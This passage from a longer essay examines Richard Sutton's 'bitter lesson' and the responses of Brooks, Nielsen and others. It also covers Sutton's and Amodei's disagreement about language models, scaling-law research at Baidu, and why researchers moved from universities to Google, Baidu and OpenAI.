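Go was harder for search than chess because a player has many more legal moves and nobody had found a simple way to score a position. Programmers spent decades writing down the patterns and rules of strong players. Sutton considers that work to have been irrelevant, or worse, once researchers learned to apply search effectively at scale, about 20 years after they had done so in chess.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined a neural network that suggested moves, another that estimated who would win, and a search that concentrated on the most promising lines. DeepMind first trained it to imitate moves from human games, then had it play against itself. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, without human games, and became stronger than AlphaGo. AlphaZero applied the same approach to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

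| Program | Knowledge of the game that people supplied | General methods |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Rules and about 8,000 features for judging positions | Alpha–beta search |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules, records of human games and some hand-made features | Neural networks, tree search, self-play |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules | Neural networks, tree search, self-play |

Go supports Sutton's argument better than chess does, because DeepMind removed a source of human knowledge and the results improved. DeepMind changed the network's design at the same time, so the before-and-after comparison is imperfect.

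People also devised the methods in the last column of the table. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview published in September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AlphaGo had required new breakthroughs. Sutton called it "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, but added that the increase in scale was large and that the search contained a further innovation. TD-Gammon used temporal difference learning, which Sutton himself had developed. A program using this method keeps an estimate of its chance of winning. If it captures a piece and the estimate rises, the rise immediately reinforces the moves that led to the capture, so the program can learn before the game ends. Without ideas of this kind, a faster computer would not have played better.

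### General methods and cheaper computation

The language researcher Anna Rogers, in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), distinguishes two common readings of Sutton. The soft reading is that methods that use computation have historically beaten methods that depend on human knowledge, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Sutton's text supports only the soft one. He wants researchers to stop building in their ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and to build "meta-methods" that can discover such things. He said more bluntly in the Sequoia interview that "You need fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

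A theorist can therefore accept the whole essay and go on inventing methods. The useful test is whether a method improves with more computation, as temporal difference learning does and the rule about rooks and pawns does not. Researchers can often get some idea of this by trying a method at several modest sizes. Brown IVL (2026), a computer vision laboratory at Brown University, accepts the lesson for its own field but still sees plenty to do in rethinking the field's tasks, representations and data.

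The essay is also a weaker argument for joining a rich company than its reputation suggests. Sutton's premise is that computation gets cheaper, which helps everybody. If falling prices were the only reason researchers could use more computation, a university group could wait several years and then run the experiments that only a company can afford today. The large labs instead increased their spending. Nielsen anticipated this when he wrote that few organisations at the time would pay more than a few thousand dollars to train a network, but that many might one day pay millions. He noted that such spending is not strictly part of an argument about unit cost, though in practice it has a similar effect. Researchers need to join a rich company only if progress depends on outspending others, which Sutton did not argue.

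### Brooks on human design and cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He mainly complained that researchers had moved their ingenuity to other parts of the system and then stopped counting its contribution.

Brooks's first example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. It applies the same small filters all over a picture, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. People built in that ability, and Brooks thought that making a network learn it would raise the cost by many orders of magnitude. Sutton had mentioned convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems still used. A year later, researchers at Google largely removed convolution from their Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches are relevant to one another. According to Nottingham's *the bitter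 lesson six years on*, it matched or beat the best existing systems once it had trained on more than 300 million images. Brooks was right that learning this ability would be expensive, but a company with enough images and machines could afford it.

Brooks also described a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this error because they know stop signs are red, and they can recognise red in different light. A network might learn the same from a big enough training set, but somebody has to collect and label the pictures. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to treat this as learning without human knowledge. The objection is strong for labelled pictures, but it applies differently to language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote but nobody labelled for them.

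Brooks also pointed out in 2019 that most problems needed their own specially designed network. That is less true now that one basic design, the transformer, is used for both text and images. This change favours Sutton, whose essay predicts that general designs will replace special ones, although it also depended on the invention of the transformer.

The rest of Brooks's reply is about the speed, power use and cost of computing. Some computer architects had told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for their computers, while a human brain runs on 20. Engineers were designing special chips to save power, but Brooks expected these to tie the hardware to particular kinds of network. Nielsen agreed that progress in chips would slow, but guessed that specialised processors and three-dimensional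 chips might still improve computation per dollar a millionfold or more over the next few decades. Labs have also bought more chips, which answers Brooks's point about speed but makes his points about power and money more serious.

Brooks warned that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, and that individuals and "even large university departments" could not. He thought this way of making progress was unsustainable, but so far it has continued for more than seven years. His warning is no reason to doubt Sutton's claim that computation wins. If anything, someone who believes Brooks about the costs and Sutton about what works has more reason to join one of those companies.

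### When data is scarce

Sutton mentions large training sets only in passing, when he discusses speech recognition. Floris den Hengst, who replied a few days after the essay appeared, thought that good datasets might matter as much as computation or more, and that for some tasks the supply of useful data has natural limits. He also defended specialised methods, arguing that they show early what a machine can do on a narrow task and so attract the money and datasets that general methods later use.

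Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam, also a vice president at the chipmaker Qualcomm, published his own response in April 2019. The following month he discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute in TWIML AI's *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*. Welling worked on the equivariant networks in the title, which are a good example of what Sutton advises against because they have a symmetry built in. If a molecule turns in space, for instance, the forces on its atoms turn with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples of molecules in many orientations. An equivariant network's predictions always follow this rule, so it needs fewer examples, and the symmetry still holds for molecules unlike any in its training data.

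Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested in reply that Sutton's lesson applies mainly where human knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. English grammar, for example, has nothing comparable to the exact symmetries that researchers can build into models in physics.

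Butler (2026), in a talk on materials science, gives evidence for both sides. Large models with few built-in assumptions did surprisingly well where data was plentiful and covered the cases of interest. Models designed around the physics could capture material responses that were absent from their training data. Sutton could answer that data will grow as computation gets cheaper. This is plausible for simulated data, but less so where someone has to make and measure a material for each example.

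Work of this kind gives researchers a reason to work outside the largest labs. Welling later co-founded CuspAI, which uses AI to design materials. In TWIML AI's *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026), he argues that physics may supply some of the ideas for the next generation of AI systems. Jan van Gemert, who heads the computer vision laboratory at Delft University of Technology, told IO Magazine that one person at Meta or Google can use more processors than his entire department. He cites Sutton's essay and deliberately works against the trend he says it describes, because he hypothesizes that knowledge of the physical world can greatly reduce the training data that vision systems need.

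### Nielsen on the meaning of "ultimately"

Nielsen accepts AlphaZero as support for Sutton, but objects that the claim that general methods are "ultimately" best could mean in five years or in a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence. The guess is reasonable, because DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips to train AlphaZero. Anyone who had followed the essay's advice in 1990 and refused to put chess knowledge into a program would have been right about the eventual outcome, but would have kept losing important matches for a generation.

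Nielsen also thinks that Sutton chose favourable examples. Engineers write the software for operating systems and pocket calculators by hand, and better mathematics has contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large numbers. He thinks that excluding these cases because they are not AI would only remove the counterexamples by definition. Nielsen thought that routinely building such software with deep learning was decades off, if it ever happened, but by early 2026 language models were writing about 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A calculator still runs ordinary code, though, even if a model wrote it.

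Nielsen ends up treating the lesson as a rule of thumb that people should check against each problem. He concedes a good deal to Sutton on psychology, writing that people who enjoy working out a solution from first principles easily mistake that enjoyment for evidence that their approach is the best one.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton disagrees with the many people who see large language models as the clearest confirmation of his essay. He told Patel that these models mimic people, and that mimicking people who understand the world is different from understanding it.

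Sutton's objection to language models starts from his view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the system can compare what it expected with what happened and correct itself. A language model learns what a person would probably write next, and Sutton argues that this gives it no standard for whether a statement is right. Patel suggested that predicting the next word is a goal, but Sutton answered that the prediction has no effect on the world. After training ends, nothing that happens in a conversation changes the model's parameters, however surprising it is.

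Patel proposed a compromise in which human text gives the model a good starting point for reinforcement learning. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system can be given the goal of finding a proof and can compute the consequences of each step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. He agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", and speculated that this is because researchers get locked into it.

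The objection about goals fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. Labs now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, which gives the models a standard of success. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview with Patel from early 2026, Amodei said that performance on a wide variety of tasks rises with the logarithm of training time in this stage. Labs are therefore starting with human knowledge and then applying a method that scales, and the starting point does not yet seem to have hindered progress.

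Sutton's complaint that models stop learning after training is harder to answer. His former student Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that the programming company Cursor does update some of its models from use, but in large batches that combine data from many users. Updating a model on one example at a time tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks the right algorithm can prevent this. His proposals include giving each parameter its own learning rate, so that most barely change with each new example, and regularly adding new units with random connections.

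### Amodei on how much data models need

Patel put a version of the objection to Amodei. He suggested that the labs might be scaling the wrong thing, because a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computation, or specially built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet.

Models train on trillions of tokens. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day would encounter about 11 million a year and fewer than 900 million in 80 years, so even one trillion words would take over a thousand lifetimes. Amodei called this difference a genuine puzzle, but one that probably does not matter.

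Amodei argues that a model's training should not be compared directly with a person's learning, because a language model begins with random parameters, while a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution produced. He places training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He compares a person's learning during life with what a trained model does inside a single conversation, where it can adapt to as much as a million tokens of new material. He expects broad reinforcement learning to produce skills that generalise, so the practice environments are not meant to teach every skill separately. He recalled that early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, while GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a wide range of web pages, could continue a pattern in a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen.

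The comparison with evolution explains why models might need more data, but it doesn't fully answer Sutton's objection. The human genome has about three billion letters, which is at most 750 megabytes of information, and it contains no knowledge of recent inventions such as spreadsheets. Much of what evolution supplied must be a good way of learning, which Sutton thinks language models lack. Amodei's better argument is that a model trained on trillions of tokens may not need to learn as efficiently as a child. That argument holds until labs run out of training data, and in areas where mistakes during practice do little harm.

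### How both sides can cite the same essay

Amodei told Patel that he had made basically the same argument as the essay in a 2017 document. Sutton thinks companies inspired by the essay may be repeating the mistake it describes. Both can cite the essay because "human knowledge" can enter a system in two ways.

Researchers can write human knowledge into a system's design, as Deep Blue's team did with rooks and pawns. In this respect language models strongly support Sutton's argument, since nobody programs grammar into them and they improve with computation. Knowledge can also enter through the training data, and language models contain more human knowledge gained this way than any earlier system. Sutton wrote in 2019 that he wanted agents "that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people had already discovered, which fits his later criticism of language models. But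 in all his examples of failure, researchers had written the knowledge into the design.

Rogers calls this the essay's loophole and attributes it to the comparison with games. A Go program can generate any number of games, all equally good evidence about Go, but text exists only if someone had a reason to write it. Rogers thinks language technology will always depend on human contributions, because human knowledge is a large part of what it models. Rogers accepts that text written by models can teach the form of a task such as summarising, but not that it can supply new facts. Sutton also considers synthetic data a mistake, but draws the opposite conclusion and wants machines to do without human text. The Decoder reports that a later paper by Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes agents that improve only through action and feedback.

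By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They showed what computation can do, but he expected their reliance on a finite internet to hold them back eventually. He told Patel that if systems that learn from experience overtake them, that will be another instance of the bitter lesson. Amodei can claim the same if language models keep improving with scale. Because the essay fits both outcomes, researchers cannot use it to choose between the two approaches. Sutton himself describes it as an observation about one period of 70 years that may not hold for the next 70.

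The two readings lead researchers to different employers. Amodei's favours a lab with very large computers and text collections. Sutton has founded a small company, Oak Lab, with Javed to work on algorithms for continual learning. They hope to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the human brain. Javed concedes that current memory chips make this impossible, but expects that to change within five to ten years.

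## From universities to Google and Baidu, 2011 to 2017

Several leading researchers left universities for technology companies years before Sutton wrote his essay. In 2011 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, helped start a Google project on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto joined Google in 2013 with two of his students. In 2014 Google bought the London company DeepMind, and Ng joined the Chinese search company Baidu. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist, soon joined Ng's group there.

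The experiments behind these moves gave mixed evidence on whether researchers needed a company's machines. Google's most famous network of the period ran on 1,000 computers, but a more influential one ran on two graphics cards at a university.

### Ng at Google and the YouTube network

By 2011, neural networks could learn to detect edges and blobs from unlabelled pictures, but not whole objects. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, suspected that slow training was part of the reason. Researchers were shrinking their datasets and networks so that training would finish in a reasonable time. Ng was one of the eight authors, and most of the others worked at Google.

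The group trained a network on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion parameters, when other large networks had around 10 million, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. It was an autoencoder, which turns a picture into a set of features and then rebuilds the picture from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy, so nobody has to label the pictures.

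The researchers then tested single units on 37,000 pictures to find ones that responded to faces. The best unit separated faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When the researchers removed pictures with faces from the training set, the best unit's score fell to 72.5%. Other units responded to human bodies and to cats, and the experiment became famous for the cat result.

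The group also ran two older methods, a different kind of autoencoder and a clustering method, on 1,000 machines for three days. Neither beat the simple filter at detecting faces, so the hardware alone did not produce this result.

The group also adapted its network to ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures. The network classified 15.8% of test pictures correctly among 22,000 categories, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. Without first learning from unlabelled pictures, the same network reached 13.6%, so this step accounted for only about a third of the improvement.

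The work is fairly good evidence of what Ng believed when he went to Google, because he and his colleagues wrote it up the same year. They thought small machines were holding the field back, and Google had large ones. But they did not discuss why anyone had taken a job there, and Ng gave up little by going, since he kept his affiliation with Stanford and used its address on the paper.

### Two graphics cards in Toronto and three machines at Stanford

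In the 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network they had trained in Toronto in less than a week. They used two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. The network had 60 million parameters and learned from about 1.3 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. The group's entry in that year's ImageNet competition had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the first five guesses.

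The Toronto network needed far less hardware than Google's, partly because of its design. Google's network had separate filters for every part of a picture, while the Toronto network reused the same filters everywhere. This technique, called convolution, is the built-in idea that Brooks later defended against Sutton. The Toronto network also learned from labels that academics had collected. Its result depended on data and fast chips, but a university could obtain both.

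A year later, Ng's Stanford group repeated part of the Google experiment. Coates, Huval and colleagues wrote in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) that 1,000 machines were probably more than most deep learning researchers could get. They trained a network similar in size to Google's in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each, and a network with 11 billion parameters on 16 machines. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's hardware at about $1 million. MIT Technology Review's profile of Ng, *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), put the cost of the Stanford system at about $20,000.

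The main difficulty was getting GPUs in different machines to work together. A GPU could calculate the adjustments to 250 million parameters in milliseconds per picture, but copying them to another machine over an ordinary network connection took at least eight seconds. Coates and his colleagues bought much faster connections. They also divided each picture into regions and gave each GPU the units for one region, so that each GPU fetched only the information its own units used. They then altered the neural network so that many units took input from the same patch of the picture. This turned scattered calculations into large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well, and more than doubled the speed.

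So a university could match Google's largest network within about two years, at a fiftieth of the cost. Researchers could also train large networks at government laboratories. Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015), in *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, trained a network with 15 billion parameters at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, using 98 machines with GPUs for eight days and about 99 million public pictures from Flickr. But companies could use the same cheap methods and buy many more GPUs, so the savings helped researchers elsewhere repeat the largest earlier experiments more than they helped them run larger ones.

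### Hinton's group and DeepMind go to Google

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, DNNresearch, soon after their ImageNet result. Google bought it in 2013 for a reported $44 million, after an auction against bidders including Microsoft and Baidu. DNNresearch had no products, so Google was paying for the three researchers. Facebook also hired Yann LeCun from New York University.

Money was one reason for the sale. Hinton has since said that he wanted to provide for his son and could not have earned enough as an academic. But he stopped the auction while the price could still have risen, because he preferred Google. When he announced the move, he wrote that at Google he would get to see what very large-scale computation could do.

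Stopping the auction early suggests a motive besides money, and Hinton named computation at the time. He had also worked at Google the previous summer and admired the people there, so colleagues may have mattered to him as much as computation. He kept a part-time post at Toronto. Krizhevsky and Sutskever joined Google through the same sale, and wanting to keep working with Hinton could explain their move as well as computation could.

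Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in 2010 to build general AI. Hassabis has explained the sale mostly as a way to speed up research, since raising money and building a business took up his time and Google could supply funds and computers. The founders also asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology, which suggests that they cared about safety as well.

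Hassabis gave most of these explanations after the sale, and the price alone would have persuaded many founders, so they are weaker evidence than Hinton's announcement. Google's computers did prove useful to DeepMind, which later trained AlphaZero on Google's chips.

### Ng's move to Baidu

Ng joined Baidu as chief scientist in May 2014. Two months later he told VentureBeat that he had thought Baidu was "the best place to advance the AI mission". According to the article, only a few companies could have appealed to him, because the work needed so much data and computation.

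That explains why he wanted to work at a large company, but not why he left Google, which had plenty of both. He praised Baidu for its speed. Kai Yu, who had started its deep-learning work, could decide to buy infrastructure "without a lot of committee meetings". Adam Gibson, co-founder of a deep-learning start-up, said that an order for 1,000 GPUs had arrived at Baidu within 24 hours and would have taken weeks or months at Google. Gibson worked at neither company, so the comparison may be exaggerated.

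The type of hardware may have mattered too. Google had built its YouTube network on ordinary processors, and Ng's Stanford group had just shown that GPUs could do similar work far more cheaply. According to Ng, Baidu was the first company to build a GPU cluster for deep learning. Baidu may have been ahead in how much compute researchers could get for their own experiments, which is the useful measure for them.

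Ng had other reasons to go. Baidu put him in charge of its research, including laboratories in Beijing and a new one in Silicon Valley, and planned to spend $300 million over five years on the new laboratory and a development office. His friend Yu urged him to come. Ng told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to work on projects that could significantly affect at least 100 million people. Pay may also have played a part, because the large internet companies were competing hard for such researchers, as the San Jose Mercury News reported in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup, hires Andrew Ng* (2014). Ng took leave from Stanford rather than resigning.

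Adam Coates, who had led the $20,000 reproduction, left Stanford with Ng and became head of the Silicon Valley laboratory. He knew from the reproduction how much a university could do with a few GPUs, but he still chose to join a company. He had worked with Ng since 2002, so loyalty could explain the choice.

In 2015 Ng told Harris, in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, that growth in computing power and data had driven much of the recent progress in machine learning, a view he called "an unpopular opinion in academia". He compared large computers to a rocket's engine and data to its fuel, because a rocket needs a big engine to get off the ground and a lot of fuel to reach orbit. He thought that for about a decade data had grown faster than the machines that could use it, but that machines were now catching up and in some cases running short of data.

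The comparison implies that data and compute are necessary but not sufficient. In the same interview, Ng told Harris that almost all of AI's economic value came from learning to match inputs to labelled outputs, and that nobody had yet found the right ideas for other kinds of learning. In 2016 he told strategy+business, for *An Advocate of Deep Learning*, that performance "just keeps going up" as his teams added data, and that the leading edge of the field was shifting towards high-performance computing. By then he was recruiting for a company that offered such computers, so he had an interest in promoting the idea, but his group at Google had already acted on the same belief in 2011.

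### Deep Speech

Baidu's new laboratory applied this approach to speech recognition. Speech systems still used the hidden Markov models of Baker and Jelinek, a dictionary that split words into basic sounds, and separate components to handle noise or different speakers. Experts tuned each part by hand. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced most of these parts with one neural network that turned sound directly into letters.

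For each short slice of a recording, the network gives a probability for each letter, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. A transcript doesn't show which slices each letter belongs to, so the group used connectionist temporal classification, a method from 2006 that adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the transcript with the slices and trains the network to increase that total.

The laboratory kept the network simple. It left out the LSTM units that earlier speech networks had used, because their extra calculations slow a GPU down, and it used only one layer that had to process the slices in order. Hannun and his colleagues wrote that earlier work with GPU clusters, including Coates's, had inspired them to first choose a design that could use many GPUs and then work on the algorithms.

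They did keep one older component, a separate model of word sequences, to correct the network's phonetic spelling mistakes, such as "bostin" for "Boston". Like Jelinek's group, they combined a score for the sound with a score for the words, but they counted word sequences in 220 million phrases from the web.

Baidu collected 5,000 hours of speech from 9,600 people reading aloud and added more than 2,000 hours from existing collections. To prepare the system for noisy places, the group mixed the speech with sounds from public videos. It made new mixtures on each pass through the data, which produced over 100,000 hours of different audio. People also change their voices when they talk over noise, so the group played loud noise through some readers' headphones.

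Deep Speech got 16.0% of words wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations, compared with 18.4% for the best previously published system. For this test, the group trained it on existing collections of telephone speech, not on Baidu's private recordings. The group also tried training on less of that speech. The table compares Deep Speech's error rates with those of a more conventional system that combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model.

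| Training audio | Conventional system | Deep Speech |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 20.5% | 25.9% |
| 2,000 hours (conventional) or 2,300 hours (Deep Speech) | 19.9% | 16.0% |

With 300 hours of audio, the system that contained more expert knowledge was clearly better than Deep Speech. More audio hardly improved that system but cut Deep Speech's errors by more than a third. Sutton later described this pattern, although the comparison slightly favours Deep Speech because the group combined four networks for the test with more audio and used only one for the test with less.

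A year later, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained *Deep Speech 2* on 11,940 hours of English speech, 8,600 of them from Baidu's internal collections. Training one network took more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, or three to six weeks on a single GPU. The group wrote its own software to train efficiently across 8 or 16 GPUs, which cut the time to between three and five days and let it try more designs.

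They also trained a network of fixed size on random samples of the data and measured the percentage of words it got wrong:

| Hours of training audio | Ordinary recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and his colleagues summed this up as about 40% less error for every tenfold increase in audio. That fits the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, but the step from 120 to 1,200 hours had cut errors on ordinary recordings by 53%. The benefit was already shrinking, perhaps because the network was too small for the larger samples.

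Better design also helped. In another experiment, the group kept the network at 38 million parameters but arranged them in more layers and added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. The error rate fell from 13.6% to 9.5%. In the table above, a similar improvement required five times as much audio.

Baidu's recordings may have attracted researchers more than its chips did. Amodei later put the price of a GPU at about $1,000, so the 16 used for one training run would have cost about $16,000, which a university could afford. Few universities could have collected 8,600 hours of transcribed speech. But the laboratory also ran many experiments, and it needed far more than 16 GPUs for them.

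### Hestness and colleagues measure the curves

The same laboratory then tested whether error fell as regularly in other fields. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) considered the search for better designs risky because it often depended on "unreliable epiphany". They thought researchers might gain more control over progress by adding data and compute.

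They took existing networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and trained them on samples that roughly doubled in size each time. At each step they looked for the network size that worked best. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

In all four fields, error followed a power law over a wide range:

ε(m) = α × m^β

Here ε is the error, m is the amount of training data, and α sets the overall level of the curve. The exponent β is negative and determines how quickly error falls. If β is −0.3, for example, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^−0.3, or about 0.5. The exponents that the group measured have very different consequences:

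| Task | β | Reduction in error from 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (first guess) | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times as much |

The measures of error differ between tasks, and the last figure is an extrapolation far beyond what the group tested. Error also cannot fall to zero, because some labels are wrong and some outcomes are unpredictable. Still, the table shows why a group working on language would want enormous amounts of text.

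Theory had not predicted these numbers. Most theoretical work gave exponents of −0.5, which would mean that four times the data halves the error, or −1, which would mean that twice the data does. Hestness and his colleagues could not explain the difference. They did not give up on theory, however, and pointed out that a method for steepening the curve for language would bring immense gains.

Hestness's group found that better designs and training rules lowered the whole curve of error against data but left its slope unchanged. In one test on text, a newer training rule reduced error by about 5%. By the group's formula, achieving the same reduction with data alone would take roughly 70% more data, whatever the starting amount. If this held generally, a new idea would be worth a fixed multiple of data, and anyone with that much more data could match it. The same doesn't always hold for compute,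 since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute increases. The group compared several older designs but not the transformer, which was only a few months old.

Parallel curves would also help small groups. If the better of two designs on a small dataset is still better on a large one, a university can search for designs with little compute and leave the largest training runs to a company. Hestness and his colleagues suggested working this way, but warned that the small dataset must be large enough for a network to do better than guessing, since otherwise the comparison is meaningless. Banko and Brill had earlier seen the ranking of methods change as they added text, so the approach can fail even when every method is learning.

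*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) called the group's power laws "strikingly consistent" but noted that they could not be used to predict the performance of a particular model. Baidu had also reached the limits of its own machines on the largest datasets.

### Amodei's route from biology to OpenAI

In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei recalls reading about the steady growth of computing power near the end of his physics degree and concluding that AI would make progress, though he didn't know how to work on it. He chose neuroscience for graduate school because the brain was the closest thing to an intelligence that he could study.

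Towards the end of graduate school, he saw neural networks start to work. He mentions AlexNet, the Toronto network, and "Quark", which is probably the transcript's mishearing of Quoc, the first name of the YouTube network's lead author. He then joined Ng's speech group at Baidu.

In a 2017 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dario Amodei explained why he had moved into AI (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He had come to think that he would understand intelligence better by building parts of it than by "studying the messiness of the brain". He also said that biology can help cure a disease, but that AI felt closer to the root of problems.

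Neither account gives Baidu's data or computers as a reason for going there. The experiments that drew him into the field had used a lot of data and, in Google's case, a lot of hardware, but he says they attracted him because they worked. Joining Ng's group was a natural way for a newcomer to learn the subject.

Amodei helped lead Deep Speech 2, although his name comes first on the paper only because the list is alphabetical. When he turned to safety, he used an example from this work. He told Wiblin that a network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe an American perfectly but do terribly with a British or Indian accent. He thought this kind of silent failure would be dangerous in systems such as self-driving cars, and that very few people were looking for general ways to prevent it.

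After about a year at Google, he moved in mid-2016 to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. He told Wiblin he went because it had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside current AI research. Compute probably didn't motivate the move, since Google had far more of it than OpenAI.

Yet Amodei cited compute when advising others in the same interview. When Wiblin asked how OpenAI or Google compared with academia, Amodei said he generally told people to come to industrial labs, among which he counted OpenAI. These labs had more resources and compute, which he thought was partly why they had been "winning the talent war". He also felt they had produced most of the groundbreaking work of the previous couple of years.

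He admitted some bias and expected many people to disagree. He still recommended a doctorate in machine learning to young students and praised university groups such as Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal. Professors could also split their time between a university and a lab, as some at OpenAI and DeepMind did.

His advice suggests that compute can influence careers indirectly, since a lab's machines may attract talented people, who in turn attract others. Compute may also matter to safety researchers. According to Amodei, OpenAI generally believed that people had to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and would then be better placed to build safety into the final system. If reaching the forefront takes a great deal of compute, researchers who hold this view need a lab that has it.

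Amodei did not think beginners needed a large lab. His advice to a 17-year-old was to stay at home, buy a GPU for about $1,000 and try to reproduce the results of recent papers.

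## OpenAI's turn from ideas to hardware, 2015 to 2019

When Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought that AI was held back more by a shortage of ideas than by a shortage of hardware. About a year later, Sutskever was telling colleagues that progress depended mostly on running very large experiments, and OpenAI's leaders were working out how to pay for them. The founders' emails from the time document this change.

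The emails became public because Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. OpenAI (2024) responded with *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a selection of emails with some passages blacked out. Other emails come from court filings. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both kinds and marks the ones that OpenAI chose to publish. These include all of Sutskever's main emails about compute, which OpenAI had an interest in publishing because they support its explanation of why it needed investors. They are good evidence of what Sutskever told Musk at the time, but weaker evidence of what else the founders had in mind.

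### Sutskever's view in 2016

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015. He thought people would develop AI in any case, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

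At first the founders worried more about people than machines. Musk told the new staff that their most important task was recruitment. According to Brockman's notes on pay from February 2016, Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a founding member, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock. Sutskever had left Google, which had far more computers than OpenAI and, by Brockman's account, would have paid him millions more. His move suggests that he did not think compute was decisive.

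In an email to Musk on 19 February 2016, Sutskever ranked ideas above hardware. Musk had suggested that the field mainly needed to work out how machines could learn "concepts". Sutskever replied that several other problems remained, including learning without labels, applying old knowledge to new tasks, learning throughout a lifetime, and language. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote, adding that computers might also be too slow but that nobody could tell. He said that top people produced such ideas, and that massive clusters of machines were well worth having but "play a less important role".

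But OpenAI was already trying to get more compute. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of cloud computing over three years for $10 million. The terms required OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products. Musk said this made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the requirement. Altman explained that OpenAI had originally wanted only spare machine time, but that the team wanted to be sure of having enough.

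### Why universities could no longer keep up

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk an update that began with compute. A lab can use its machines to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly, and Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to the big experiments.

Sutskever thought this explained why universities had kept up for so long. When each experiment had to fit on one machine with a few GPUs, Google could train a thousand networks at once, but none larger than a university could train. He thought running more experiments was "not a great advantage".

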